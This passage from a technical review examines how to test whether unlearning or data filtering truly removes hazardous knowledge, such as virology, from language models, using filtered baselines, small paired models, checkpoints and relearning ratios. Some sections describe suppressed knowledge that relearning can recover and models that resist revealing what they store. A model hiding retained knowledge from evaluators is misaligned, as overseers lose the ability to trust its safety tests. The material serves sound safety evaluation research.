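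Testing a model by training it on unrelated text, such as WikiText, is less informative about continued training. A model that has undergone continued training has already read a large amount of text unrelated to the target subject. If such text could bring the knowledge back, it probably would have done so then. A flat score after training on WikiText is therefore expected whether the knowledge is gone or suppressed in a way that unrelated text does not disturb. The tester still has to try relearning with text on the subject.

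### Reading about an unfamiliar subject

A model trained without data on a subject can still answer questions about a passage on it. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, then tested their models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract, but when given it they did almost as well as an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data. The unfiltered model may have kept a small lead because it could combine the abstract with what it had learned in training.

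Models with circuit breaking, by contrast, often failed to answer even when the abstract contained the answer. Ignorance alone wouldn't explain this, so testing a treated model with the abstract is a simple check. If the model can't use facts in the abstract, the treatment has damaged its reading or taught it to avoid the subject, and its low score without the abstract is poor evidence that it has lost the facts. A good score with the abstract is not a sign of hidden knowledge.

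### Anthropic's smaller gap

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic filtered information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of the training data. They report a 33% relative reduction in performance on harmful questions, measured as accuracy above chance. The questions had four options, so guessing would score 25%. Accuracy fell 2.9 percentage points, from 33.7% for the unfiltered model to 30.8% for the filtered one, which reduced the margin above chance from 8.7 points to 5.8. Relative to the original accuracy, the reduction would be about 9%.

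The filtered model thus kept two thirds of its advantage over guessing. It may have learned from documents the filter missed or from related science, or it may have used clues in the answer options. Chen and colleagues did not try to separate these explanations, and they left relearning to future work.

This was a reasonable result for a safeguard, since the researchers found no significant loss on the harmless tests at their chosen filter setting. But the model would be hard to use as an ignorant baseline, because the whole gap is 2.9 points and each score has a stated uncertainty of 0.4. An error of 0.4 points in a treated model's score would change the gap-closed score by 0.14. The same error would change it by 0.03 on the cloze questions of O'Brien and colleagues, where the gap was almost 12 points with the strong filter.

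### Documents that the filter misses

Filter errors are the most direct source of leakage. The term list of O'Brien and colleagues caught 98% of the relevant documents in a labelled test set. If a training corpus contained a billion tokens on the subject and the filter missed 2% of them, the model meant to be ignorant of it would still be trained on 20 million.

The test set also consisted largely of scientific papers and rewritten versions of them. The researchers did not measure the filter's error rate on the training text, because labelling enough of it would have been too difficult. They inferred that the filter worked well from the near-chance scores of the resulting models. That inference is sensible if the aim is a safe model, but it is weaker support for a baseline, because it uses the low scores as evidence that the filter worked, when the filter is supposed to be the evidence that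 low scores mean ignorance. A model that cannot answer the questions may still have read enough to learn the subject faster.

Chen and colleagues found that a classifier's test results can be a poor guide to how well it filters. They compared several classifiers on artificial documents, and a large model given written instructions on what to flag did best. When they added this classifier as a second step to their filter, the model trained on the filtered text did slightly better on the harmful questions than one trained on unfiltered text. They suspect the real documents differed too much from the artificial ones.

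To see how much missed documents matter, Shilov and colleagues trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the target subject. They let a known share of the Spanish stories through the filter. The models became much better at predicting Spanish even when that share was small. The Spanish text totaled about 720 million tokens, so a filter that missed only 1% would have let through about 7 million, which may be enough to learn a simple subject.

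*Under the Influence* (2026) reports a similar problem with English grammar. The researchers filtered out the sentences that would teach a model a particular construction. With larger amounts of training text, accuracy fell to chance or below for every construction except the one governing which quantity words can follow "there is" or "there are". They suspect that the filter missed some examples, and note that this construction is easy to learn in general. Leakage is likely to distort a baseline most in the easiest parts of a subject, since a few missed examples are enough to teach them.

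### What the remaining text still teaches

A model can learn part of a subject from related data, so even a perfect filter would not guarantee ignorance. As Maiwald and colleagues increased the size of their models from 8 million to 3 billion weights, those trained on unfiltered data improved by 0.196 in ranking viral mutations. Those trained without any viral proteins improved by 0.071, or 36% as much, presumably because they learned patterns from other proteins that also apply to viruses.

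The effect of filtering varied greatly between virus families. In the largest model, filtering lowered the correlation by 0.342 for the family that includes HIV, but by only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. The filtered model is therefore a useful baseline for the first family but almost useless as one for the second, where the model does about as well without the viral data as with it.

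Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) give another example in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They trained a small model on children's stories, leaving out three of the 48 story categories, including stories about deadlines and time limits. The filtered model still predicted deadline stories as well as an unfiltered model that had completed 65% of its training, presumably because deadline stories have a lot in common with other stories.

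Whether this is a flaw in the baseline depends on the question. If researchers want to know whether continued training has undone the effect of the removed documents, the comparison should include anything the treated and filtered models could learn from the retained text, since both have read it. Yoon and colleagues take this view of abilities in general, and let a treated model keep an ability if a model retrained without the documents would have it too. But if the developer wants to claim that the treated model doesn't know the subject, matching the filtered model is enough only if the filtered model doesn't know it either.

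*Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) avoids the term "gold-standard oracle" for a reference model trained from scratch on filtered data. The retained data may overlap with what was removed, and the model reflects one of several equally valid training recipes.

One remedy is to test only what the removed documents taught. This requires both the filtered and the unfiltered model, because questions that both answer correctly, or that neither can answer, don't show whether a treatment has worked. Few questions may remain. *Under the Influence* filtered out the text that supported a set of facts and found only 52 facts that the unfiltered model knew and the filtered one did not. With Wikipedia as the training text, it found 261.

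### Filters that remove too much

A filter that catches nearly all the relevant documents usually catches many irrelevant ones too. Only 44% to 58% of the documents that O'Brien and colleagues' term list flagged in the labelled test sets were about the target subject. Even after the classifier reviewed the flagged documents, the discarded ones included a news report on oil prices and an article about a basketball tournament, both of which mentioned COVID-19.

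Filtering can distort the baseline if it removes neighbouring science, though losing a few sports articles does no harm. Chen and colleagues found that aggressive filtering mainly reduced performance on ordinary chemistry and biology. A baseline that lacks basic cell biology will be slow to learn virology. The treated model may learn it faster because it still knows cell biology, which would look like hidden knowledge of virology.

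Shilov and colleagues' results give an idea of how large this effect can be. Their weak filter removed only biology articles, and their strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The weakly filtered model needed 85 million tokens to relearn biology, and the strictly filtered one needed 92 million. A third model was trained on all the data and then underwent RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts the model's internal representation of a subject. It needed only 13 million tokens. Its relearning ratio is 0.15 with the weakly filtered model as the baseline and 0.14 with the strictly filtered one, and both are clear evidence of stored knowledge.

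A treated model that needed 88 million tokens would be slightly slower than the model trained on weakly filtered data and slightly faster than the one trained on strictly filtered data. Researchers who can train two reference models should therefore use a weak filter for one and a strict filter for the other, and distrust any verdict that depends on which model they compare against.

### Few runs and missing twins

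Most researchers cannot afford to train even one such model. O'Brien and colleagues calculate that training one model took about 15,600 chip-hours, or five days on 128 Nvidia H100 chips. That would cost about $63,000 at $4 per chip-hour, the price Maiwald and colleagues assume for the same chip. The contract for all the project's pretraining totalled $476,000. Training the nineteen filtered models needed for the significance test described earlier would cost about $1.2 million at this modest size. Roland and colleagues consider it prohibitively expensive to train several filtered versions of a leading model.

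O'Brien and colleagues report one model for each filtering recipe. Their error bars come from repeated attacks on the same model, so they don't show how much a second pretraining run would have differed. The spread across the four main combinations of filters is a rough substitute. Cloze scores ranged from 24.4% to 26.8% and multiple-choice scores from 34.0% to 36.8%. These differences reflect the choice of filters as well as chance, and they are small compared with the gap between the filtered models and the unfiltered one.

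Outsiders have more trouble judging a released model, because they rarely have its training text and the developer has rarely trained a filtered twin. It is also common for a filtered model to have no unfiltered twin. The developers of Evo 2, an open model of DNA sequences, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Other researchers later trained it on such genomes and improved some of its abilities. But as Maiwald and colleagues point out, nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed without the filtering, so this training closed an unknown share of the gap that the filtering caused.

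The models of O'Brien and colleagues can't replace the missing filtered versions of stronger models. On multiple-choice questions about the target subject, their unfiltered model scored 43%, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model of similar size that Meta trained on far more text, scored 65%. A filtered model with so much less training is not a fair comparison for the Llama model in a relearning test.

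Researchers can use these public models to test continued training itself, by training the unfiltered model further on retained text and comparing it with the filtered model. The filtered model should receive the same extra training, because otherwise the unfiltered model would have been trained on more text in total. If the unfiltered model still relearned the subject much faster, there would be little reason to trust the method on a model with no filtered counterpart. If the two relearned it at similar speeds, that would be more limited evidence for the method, since larger models learn more of the subject and may not lose it as easily.

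## Small models trained from scratch as stand-ins

Most research groups cannot afford to train a full-size filtered model, but they can afford a small one. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for every token, so a smaller model trained on less text costs far less. O'Brien and colleagues' models of 6.9 billion weights cost about $63,000 each, by the estimate above. At the same price per operation, and with 20 training tokens per weight, a model of 1.03 billion weights would cost about $350 and one of 113 million weights about $4. Nineteen filtered models of the smaller size, enough for the significance test described earlier, would cost less than $100.

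Small models are bad at more than the target subject. If a small filtered model scores 25% on virology questions, the cause could be the filter or the size, because an unfiltered model that small might also score 25%. Rathi and Radford had this problem in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, where they filtered medicine out of the training text of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. Below 1.8 billion, even the models trained on all the medical text did too badly on multiple-choice exams to show whether filtering had any effect. At 1.8 billion, they still had to train on a selection of educational web pages, because models trained on ordinary web text did poorly on the medical tests.

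Differences in model size also distort relearning tests. Maiwald and colleagues found that their larger protein models improved more with each step of relearning, so a small baseline can make a large treated model look as if it had kept hidden knowledge.

The opposite error is also possible: a large treated model with some hidden knowledge could be misjudged as ignorant. This could happen if each model has to reach the level of an unfiltered model of its own size. A small unfiltered model has little knowledge, so its level is easy to reach. The two smallest protein models had caught up by the first measurement, after about 130 million tokens, and the larger ones took longer. The large treated model could therefore need more tokens than a small ignorant model, despite its hidden knowledge.

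### Comparing pairs of the same size

Both errors come from comparing models of different sizes. A sound experiment compares only models of the same size, and repeats the comparison with larger models to show how the result changes.

1. Choose at least three sizes and scale down the large model's recipe, keeping the same design and the same mixture of text.
2. At each size, train one model on all the text and one on the filtered text, for the same number of tokens. Repeat the smallest pairs with several seeds. Check that the unfiltered model has a measurable advantage on the target subject, since otherwise there is nothing to remove.
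3. Apply the planned continued training to the unfiltered model, in proportion. If the large model will receive extra text equal to 5% of its pretraining, so should the small one. Give the filtered model the same extra text.
4. Calculate the gap-closed score and the relearning ratio within each pair.
5. Work out how these figures change with size, and extend the trend to the large model.

Suppose the relearning ratio is 0.8 at 100 million weights, 0.6 at 300 million and 0.45 at 1 billion. It falls by a quarter each time the model roughly triples in size, so we should expect about 0.25 at 10 billion weights. Testing only the smallest pair would have made the method look nearly successful. Raw scores and token counts are no use for this forecast because they mix the effect of the treatment with the effect of size. Dividing one model's token count by its twin's removes much of the effect of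 size.

The result is a forecast about a method, and it could be wrong for the large model. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) examines what researchers can learn from substitutes for large training runs that use less computation. A controlled experiment can show a causal effect in small models, but only a larger run can show whether the effect carries over. The paper cites a model of 67 billion weights whose developers accurately predicted its performance from runs with a thousandth of the computation. It also cites predictions that failed when the mixture of training text changed, which is worrying here because filtering changes the mixture. A partial safeguard is to leave the largest pair out of the calculation at first and check whether the trend from the smaller pairs predicts its result.

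The learning rate of the small runs also matters. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) tested whether choices of training text rank in the same order on small models as on large ones. The rank correlation was below 0.75 at standard learning rates and above 0.92 at lower rates. Researchers who use pairs of small models to choose between versions of continued training could therefore pick the wrong one for the large model. However, the study ranked text by how well models performed after training on it, and the correlations may be different when versions of continued training are ranked by how well they remove knowledge.

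Another way to save computation is to keep the model at full size and train it on less text, which König and colleagues call under-training. This avoids the mismatch in size, but a briefly trained model may lose its knowledge more easily, which would make the treatment look more effective than it is.

### Loss-matched slowdown

Testing small models requires a measure that still works when exam scores are at chance, and testers usually use text loss. They take the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token in a passage, then average over all the tokens. A lower loss means better prediction. Loss falls smoothly as models grow, so differences can be measured even in small models.

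A difference in loss is hard to interpret by itself, so Rathi and Radford convert it into computation. They take a filtered model, measure its loss on medical articles, and estimate how much computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. The loss-matched slowdown is

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C_{\text{filtered}}}{C_{\text{unfiltered}}}$$

where the first C is the computation that went into the filtered model and the second is the computation that would give an unfiltered model the same loss. A slowdown of 1 means that filtering had no effect.

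They compared two ways of filtering. Document filtering discards a whole document if a classifier labels it medical. Token filtering keeps the document and acts only on its medical words and phrases. In one version, those tokens stay in the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict them. The stricter version, called removal, also replaces them with a blank marker in the input.

For the model with 1.8 billion weights, document filtering gave a slowdown of about 30, and token removal gave a slowdown of more than 7,000. The amount of training text was proportional to model size, so training computation grew with the square of the number of weights. The model trained on filtered documents therefore predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million weights, and the model trained with token removal did about as well as an unfiltered model with about 22 million.

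The gap between the two methods shows how much medical content appears in documents about other things. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only about 23% contained no medical tokens, so more than half of the collection must have passed the document filter with some medical content.

The slowdown also grew with model size. An unfiltered model's loss falls with computation C roughly as C<sup>−α</sup>, where α is a small positive number. Rathi and Radford found that the filtered models' loss on medical text fell more slowly, with a smaller exponent β, so the slowdown grows in proportion to C<sup>1−β/α</sup>. If β were half of α, a hundredfold increase in computation would make the slowdown ten times larger. A researcher who trained only the smallest pair and assumed the same slowdown for larger models would greatly underestimate the effect of filtering on them.

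The figure of 7,000 calls for caution, because with a small α the conversion turns moderate differences in loss into enormous ratios. If α were 0.05, a loss 19% higher would give a slowdown of about 30, and a loss 56% higher would give one of about 7,000. The figure also apparently depends on extending the unfiltered models' line below the range of the experiment, where nothing confirms that it stays straight. The largest model used roughly 900 times as much computation as the smallest, so a seven-thousandth of its computation is less than any unfiltered model in that range received.

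Shilov and colleagues made the same conversion for their Wikipedia models of 254 million weights, and their results show that it can also help in choosing a baseline. Their weak and strict filters both reduced the model's effective computation on biology by 95% or 96%, a 20- to 25-fold slowdown. On neighbouring subjects such as medicine and chemistry, the weak filter reduced it by 7% and the strict one by 67%. The two models look almost equally ignorant of biology, but the strictly filtered one would be a poor baseline because it also lacks much of the knowledge that helps a model learn biology.

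### What the choice of filter does to the verdict

Rathi and Radford also ran a relearning test, which shows how much the verdict on a treated model can depend on the baseline. They applied RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a model's internal representation of a subject, and then trained each model on medical articles until it matched the unfiltered model's loss. At 1.8 billion weights, the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the RMU model, and the token-removal model needed 13 times as many. The RMU model's relearning ratio is therefore about 0.67 against the document-filtered model and 0.08 against the token-removal model.

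The right ratio depends on the retained text. If developers plan to discard whole documents and continue training on the rest, the document-filtered model has read the same kind of text as the treated model will, including the scattered medical passages, so it is the fairer comparison for the effect of the treatment. The token-removal model comes closer to real ignorance of medicine, but it may also learn slowly for an irrelevant reason. It has hardly ever seen many medical words, so it probably has to learn to process them before it can learn facts about them.

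One of their experiments resembles continued training on filtered text. Rathi and Radford trained models of up to 521 million weights normally at first, then stopped training them to predict medical tokens. Filtering that began 40% of the way through training was about ten times less effective than filtering from the beginning. After the remaining 60% of training, the models still predicted medical text much better than models that had never been trained to predict it. This is discouraging for continued training, which is usually much shorter. The evidence is only indirect, however, because the models could still read medical tokens as context, and the measure was text loss, which does not distinguish removal from suppression.

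### Trends that point in different directions

The filtering gap also grows with model size in other studies. Roland and colleagues trained filtered and unfiltered models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. The subjects they filtered out included nuclear physics, cybersecurity and the programming language Lisp. At each size, they found the point in the unfiltered model's training where its loss matched the filtered model's. That point was further back for larger models.

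They suspect that a small model improves on any subject mostly by learning general features of language, which it can pick up from other text. As models grow, more of the improvement comes from learning the subject itself, and a filtered model misses that part. If so, very small pairs are a weak test of continued training, because the unfiltered model never learned much virology. A treatment that appears to remove that knowledge may only have removed the little that a small model can hold.

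The studies have conflicting results on relearning. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining computation to catch up. Maiwald and colleagues expected a similar result with protein models, but their larger models needed a larger share. These larger models learned faster but started further behind, and the second effect was stronger.

The studies may disagree partly because they used different amounts of training. Maiwald and colleagues trained every size on about 315 billion tokens, whereas Rathi and Radford trained their larger models on more text. As total training grows, the same amount of relearning becomes a smaller share of it. The studies also differed in subject, design and kind of data. They therefore don't provide a general rule for how many tokens a large ignorant model would need. Estimating the trend requires pairs that share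 the large model's subject and training recipe.

Even if the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grows with size among small models, it may not keep growing. Rathi and Radford warn that very capable models might learn a subject from the few examples that slip through a filter. The gap would then shrink beyond some size, and researchers could not predict this from experiments on smaller models.

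### Models that learn more slowly than ignorant ones

Pairs of small models also show how a relearning ratio can rise far above 1. For *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi trained models at four sizes between 113 million and 1.03 billion weights, with medicine as the target subject. They filtered out the most strongly medical documents, which made up 20% of the text. They also applied suppression to some models throughout pretraining. After every 50 ordinary training steps on the filtered text, these models took one step of gradient ascent, described earlier, on discarded medical documents to make those documents less probable.

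They then trained each model on medical articles from the PubMed collection until it predicted unseen PubMed text as well as the unfiltered model of the same size. For comparison, they applied RMU to the finished filtered models. The table gives the tokens needed, in millions. The last column is the suppressed model's count divided by the filtered model's.

| Weights | Filtered | Filtered, then RMU | Filtered and suppressed | Ratio |
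|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3.1 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4.1 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 13.5 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20.4 |

The ratio of 20 indicates resistance to learning, not deeper ignorance. The filtered model is a reference point on this scale, and other models can score above or below it. Glarou and Jaggi prefer a higher ratio because they want to make misuse harder, but the target for judging removal is 1.

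The models' behaviour before relearning confirms that the suppressed ones were not simply ignorant. At 521 million weights, the filtered model's loss on PubMed text was 0.23 higher than the unfiltered model's, so its probability for the correct next token was on average (geometric mean) about 79% of the unfiltered model's. The suppressed model's loss was 11.1 higher than the unfiltered model's, so its probability was on average less than a sixty-thousandth of the unfiltered model's. A model trained without medical text still assigns reasonable probability to the ordinary English in a medical article, but the suppressed model had learned to give even those words very low probability.

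Resistance to relearning can hide stored knowledge. In *DETER*, RMU made filtered models 34% to 47% slower to relearn medicine, although they had little medical knowledge for it to disrupt. If RMU had a similar effect in Rathi and Radford's experiment, it made their model look more ignorant than it was, and without that effect the ratio of 0.67 would have been nearer 0.45. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different training settings. Researchers should also give the filtered model in each pair the same continued training, so that they can measure any slowdown in a model that had nothing to forget and allow for it.

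Glarou and Jaggi also applied suppression to small models whose training text still included the medical documents. Those models also became harder to retrain. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that a larger model might have the capacity both to learn medicine and to resist showing that knowledge.

The filtered models caught up after only about three relearning steps of 40,960 tokens each, which limits the differences the test can detect. A ratio of 20 is clear enough, but a treated model with a ratio of 0.7 would need about two steps instead of three, and a small change in the order of the text could make the same difference. Smaller steps or a harder target would make ratios near 1 easier to measure. The published figures are averages over three relearning runs, but each model comes from a single pretraining run, so they don't show how much filtered models from different pretraining runs would differ.

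### Text loss can recover before the facts do

Three training steps seem far too few to learn medicine, and the filtered models had not learned it. *DETER* also reports a task loss, which is higher when a model assigns a lower probability to the correct answers to medical questions and the prompt includes no answer options. At 521 million weights, the filtered model's task loss was 1.37 higher than the unfiltered model's before relearning. Once its loss on PubMed text had caught up, its task loss was still 1.54 higher, so the gap in answering questions had not narrowed. The results at 113 and 224 million weights were similar.

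The likely explanation is that predicting most tokens in an article depends on style and common vocabulary, which recur in every article, while a fact about one drug may appear in a single sentence. About 120,000 tokens amount to some 60 passages of 2,048 tokens each, which were enough to teach the model the style of medical articles but could hardly contain the answers to nearly 23,000 test questions. The unfiltered model had learned medicine from web pages and had no extra training on PubMed, so the filtered model could probably make up for missing facts with a better grasp of the style. This is an inference from the pattern of results, since Glarou and Jaggi did not test the causes separately. Some of the remaining gap may also come from the relearning itself, which made the model slightly worse at questions on other subjects.

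The order varies. In Maiwald and colleagues' largest protein models, the ability to rank viral mutations recovered after 5 to 7 exaFLOPs of training, while the ability to predict viral sequences took the 14 to 24 mentioned above. Ranking mutations may depend on broad patterns that many related proteins share, which would let a model recover this ability from fewer examples. The two tests also covered different sets of viruses, which could account for some of the difference.

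A relearning ratio based on text loss can therefore be a misleading measure of whether facts remain. Suppose continued training removes a model's knowledge of the style of medical articles but leaves the facts in its weights. The treated model and the filtered model might then need the same few steps to recover the style, giving a ratio of 1. Measuring both models' task loss during relearning would reveal the stored facts if the treated model's task loss fell sooner. Task loss is useful even for models too small to give useful exam scores. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, this was the case at 113 million weights, where the filtered model's medical task loss was already 1.4 higher than the unfiltered model's.

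## Checkpoints saved before the subject was learned

A large training run produces a series of checkpoints, and one may date from before the model learned the target subject. Such a checkpoint is an appealing baseline because it has the same design as the treated model, began from the same random weights and needs no new training. Developers usually have checkpoints already, because they save them for experiments and in case training fails (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2025, *Revisiting the Past*). Outsiders depend on open model families such as Pythia and OLMo, whose developers publish checkpoints from throughout training.

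### Finding where the subject emerges

An emergence curve shows how well a model does on a subject at successive checkpoints. To draw one, a researcher gives every checkpoint the same test and measures its text loss on a fixed set of articles about the subject. Loss on virology articles, for example, falls throughout training because the model gets better at English, so the researcher also needs a loss curve for a subject that the training text covered evenly throughout. If virology loss drops sharply at some point and the other loss does not, the model has probably started training on virology text.

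The test curve depends on how the questions are asked. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tracked 230 facts across 105 checkpoints of a 7-billion-weight OLMo model. They tested each fact in six formats, including sentence completion and multiple choice, with ten phrasings per format. They counted a fact as having emerged in a format once the average probability of the right answer, adjusted for chance, passed 0.6. In 47.9% of the cases they could check, the model could give a fact in one format but not in another format it could handle. A multiple-choice curve can therefore stay flat even when the model has knowledge that another format would reveal.

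A model may have read about the subject even if its curve is flat in every format. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, resumed the training of OLMo checkpoints and inserted invented passages, some of them ten times at intervals of 100 steps. The probability of the invented facts rose sharply after each exposure and then decayed. The gain shrank by about the same amount each time the number of steps since the exposure grew tenfold.

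Chang and colleagues suggest that a model starts to give a fact only when these gains have built up enough. If the exposures are too far apart, each gain decays before the next arrives, and the model never gives the fact, however long training continues. A checkpoint may therefore have been trained on many passages about a rare virus and still score at chance. The probability of the correct answer is a more sensitive measure because it rises before the score does.

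A single checkpoint can also be misleading. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) reports that email addresses a model had stopped reproducing sometimes reappeared at later checkpoints, when new training text shared word sequences with them. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), researchers planted single copies of documents at different points in the training of OLMo 2 models. Tracking the documents through training showed that most of the trace they left was overwritten. This was not visible at the final checkpoint, where early documents were about as detectable as later ones. The model had seen the later documents more recently but at a lower learning rate, and these two effects roughly offset each other.

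### Three patterns of exposure

Whether a usable checkpoint exists depends on when the subject entered the training text. The best case is a single late block, such as a collection of medical papers that a developer adds after general pretraining. The curves for the subject stay level with the comparison curves and then bend sharply. A checkpoint saved just before the bend has had no training on the material but has had nearly all the other training. To study memorisation, *Hubble* (2025) trained a set of models with passages inserted 256 times within similarly limited stretches of training. Recall rose as the passages appeared, peaked at the last one, and then decayed.

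Developers may instead increase the share of training text about a subject that was present from the start. The curve then climbs slowly before it steepens, so a checkpoint saved before the steep part contains less knowledge of the subject than later ones but still contains some.

If the subject is spread evenly through the text, the curve rises as the model learns everything else, so any checkpoint early enough to lack the subject also lacks most other knowledge. Common facts tend to behave this way. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that OLMo's recall of facts levelled off early for English and many other languages, and that frequent facts already had an advantage at early checkpoints. Knowledge of individual facts can still change while the curve is level. *LMEnt* (2025), which traces individual facts back to the training text, found that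 its model kept learning some facts and forgetting others throughout training.

The pattern of exposure also affects how hard the subject is to remove. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a model on the same four datasets in different orders and used gradient ascent to unlearn one of them. In a Llama model with a billion weights, the log-probability of the unwanted responses fell by 7.9 if the model had learned that dataset first, but by only 0.18 if it had learned it last. A treatment tested on one pattern of exposure may do much worse on another. They studied methods that train only on the material to be forgotten, so the effect could be different for continued training on retained text.

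### The checkpoint in the Deep Ignorance suite

O'Brien and colleagues released a checkpoint of their unfiltered model, saved after it had trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and before the final 50 billion tokens of training. That last stage included 11.5 billion tokens of academic papers and 3.7 billion of Wikipedia. The researchers made it rich in science to raise the unfiltered model's score on the target subject. Because the checkpoint predates this stage, it might seem to be a ready-made ignorant baseline.

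The filter statistics suggest that the checkpoint saved before the final stage is less informed about virology but not ignorant of it. The researchers' most selective filter flagged 0.94% of documents in the web stage and 2.02% in the final stage, or about 3.9 million documents before the checkpoint and 1.8 million after it. Flagged documents were nearly five times as common per token in the final stage, but that stage was so short that two thirds of them came earlier. A scientific paper probably teaches more virology than a web page does, so the final stage may have contributed more than its share of flagged documents implies.

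The suite also includes checkpoints from the same point in training for models that read filtered web text. A researcher could train the filtered and unfiltered checkpoints on virology papers and compare how many tokens each needed to learn the subject. The difference would show how much of a head start the unfiltered web text had given.

### Less training of every kind

The main problem with an earlier checkpoint is that it has had less training on everything. The checkpoint from O'Brien and colleagues also missed 8.4 billion tokens of Flan, a collection of instructions and questions in many formats, including multiple choice. The finished models had trained on enough of these questions that another 99,000 multiple-choice documents raised their scores on the target subject by only about two points. The earlier checkpoint lacked this training, which could lower its multiple-choice score.

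The effect on relearning is harder to predict. Chang and colleagues compared checkpoints trained on about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, and found that the less trained ones did not learn more slowly. Each exposure to an invented passage produced a similar jump in probability at all three checkpoints.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) found that later checkpoints learned less well in *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*. They trained OLMo checkpoints on 205,000 medical texts from PubMed, mixed with 130 invented paragraphs that each appeared ten times. Checkpoints from late in pretraining improved least on the invented facts, and their general ability declined most. Kim and colleagues think this is because later models rely on a smaller part of their internal memory, so new facts keep overwriting the same places. When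 the researchers increased the activity of the unused parts, the final model learned better.

The two studies may disagree because they measured different things. Chang and colleagues measured the jump right after each exposure, while Kim and colleagues measured what was left at the end of training. If Kim and colleagues' result carries over to relearning, an early checkpoint needs too few tokens to learn the subject. This makes the relearning ratio too high, so a treated model with hidden knowledge can look ignorant. Researchers can check for this by teaching the checkpoint and the treated model some invented paragraphs and comparing how fast they learn.

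### Branching from the checkpoint

A better solution is to give the checkpoint the training it missed, without the target subject:

1. Choose a checkpoint from before most of the subject arrived, and restore the training algorithm's state and learning rate from that moment.
2. Train on the rest of the original text with the subject filtered out, adding other text until the total number of tokens matches the original model's.
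3. Give the model the same continued training that the treated model received.

The resulting model, a branched checkpoint, has the same early history and amount of training as the treated model. It should also be about as familiar with the test format, as long as the filter leaves the practice questions in.

O'Brien and colleagues did not train this control, but their unfiltered checkpoint would be a convenient place to start because the original run also restarted its learning rate there. Training on the remaining 50 billion tokens, an eleventh of the full run, would cost about $5,700 at the price used earlier, but the model would already have trained on the 3.9 million earlier documents. Branching after 250 billion tokens would roughly halve that number if the documents were evenly spread, but it would cost about $34,000. Starting from the beginning would mean paying for a full-size filtered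 model.

Early exposure can matter long afterwards. In *Lost but not erased* (2026), researchers trained speech models on one language and then on another until they stopped improving, a sequence similar to that of the Korean adoptees described earlier. When retrained on the first language, these models learned it faster than models without the early exposure. Rathi and Radford's experiment, in which filtering began partway through training, also suggests that early exposure has a lasting effect.

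The branched checkpoint has in effect also undergone continued training on filtered text, so its early knowledge may be suppressed rather than absent. This makes the comparison a one-sided test. If the treated model relearns the subject clearly faster than the branched checkpoint, it has almost certainly kept some knowledge, because any suppressed knowledge in the branched checkpoint would speed up that model's relearning too. If they relearn at the same speed, the treated model may have lost what it learned after the branch point, but both models may still have what they learned before it.

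*Rewind-to-Delete* (Mu and Klabjan, 2024) turns a similar idea into an unlearning method with a formal guarantee. The developer goes back to a checkpoint from shortly before the end of training and continues without the unwanted data. Earlier training steps also used that data, so the method adds random noise to the weights to mask its remaining influence. If nobody saved a checkpoint, the method can approximately reconstruct one by reversing the last training steps.

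### Subtracting what a checkpoint learns

Rezaei and colleagues use earlier checkpoints to treat a model. Their method, Model State Arithmetic, starts from a checkpoint with weights θ₀ that has not yet seen the documents to be forgotten. They train it on those documents, which gives new weights θ₁. The difference between the two is the forget vector, an estimate of how the documents change a model's weights. They then subtract a multiple of it from the weights of the final model, θ_D:

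$$\theta_{\text{unlearned}} = \theta_D - \alpha\,(\theta_1 - \theta_0)$$

The number α sets how much to subtract, and the researchers choose it by testing several values on a small set of questions. They can also add a second vector, obtained by training the checkpoint on a sample of text they want the model to retain. They start from an earlier checkpoint because the final model has already been trained on the documents, and training it on them again would give a poorer estimate of their effect.

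They tested the method on OLMo 2 7B, which had been trained on about 4 trillion tokens before they taught it the invented authors from TOFU. They tried to remove a tenth of the authors and compared the result with an "ideal" model that had been taught only the others. Another language model judged whether each answer about an author they had tried to remove was closest to the ideal model's answer, the true answer or one of several wrong ones. The table shows how often the ideal model's answer was judged closest, and how often answers about the remaining authors were still acceptable.

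| Tokens the checkpoint had read | Closest to the ideal model | Remaining authors |
|---|---|---|
| 500 billion | 31% | 64% |
| 2,207 billion | 40% | 85% |
| 3,691 billion | 44% | 85% |
| 3,859 billion | 45% | 83% |
| About 4 trillion (just before the authors) | 42% | 82% |
| No unlearning | 14% | 94% |

The best of the other unlearning methods reached 30% in the first column. RMU reached only 8%, because it often made the model refuse to answer. It is unclear how 45% compares with what a perfect method would reach, because even two ideal models with different seeds would not fully agree.

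The choice of checkpoint mattered less when the documents contained false statements about real people and other well-known subjects. Training on these documents had lowered OLMo's accuracy on questions about those subjects from 49.8% to 37.6%. Subtracting the forget vector raised it to 47.8% with the nearest checkpoint and to 45.7% with the one from 500 billion tokens, recovering 84% and 66% of the lost accuracy. Rezaei and colleagues suspect that false statements change the weights in an unusually distinctive way.

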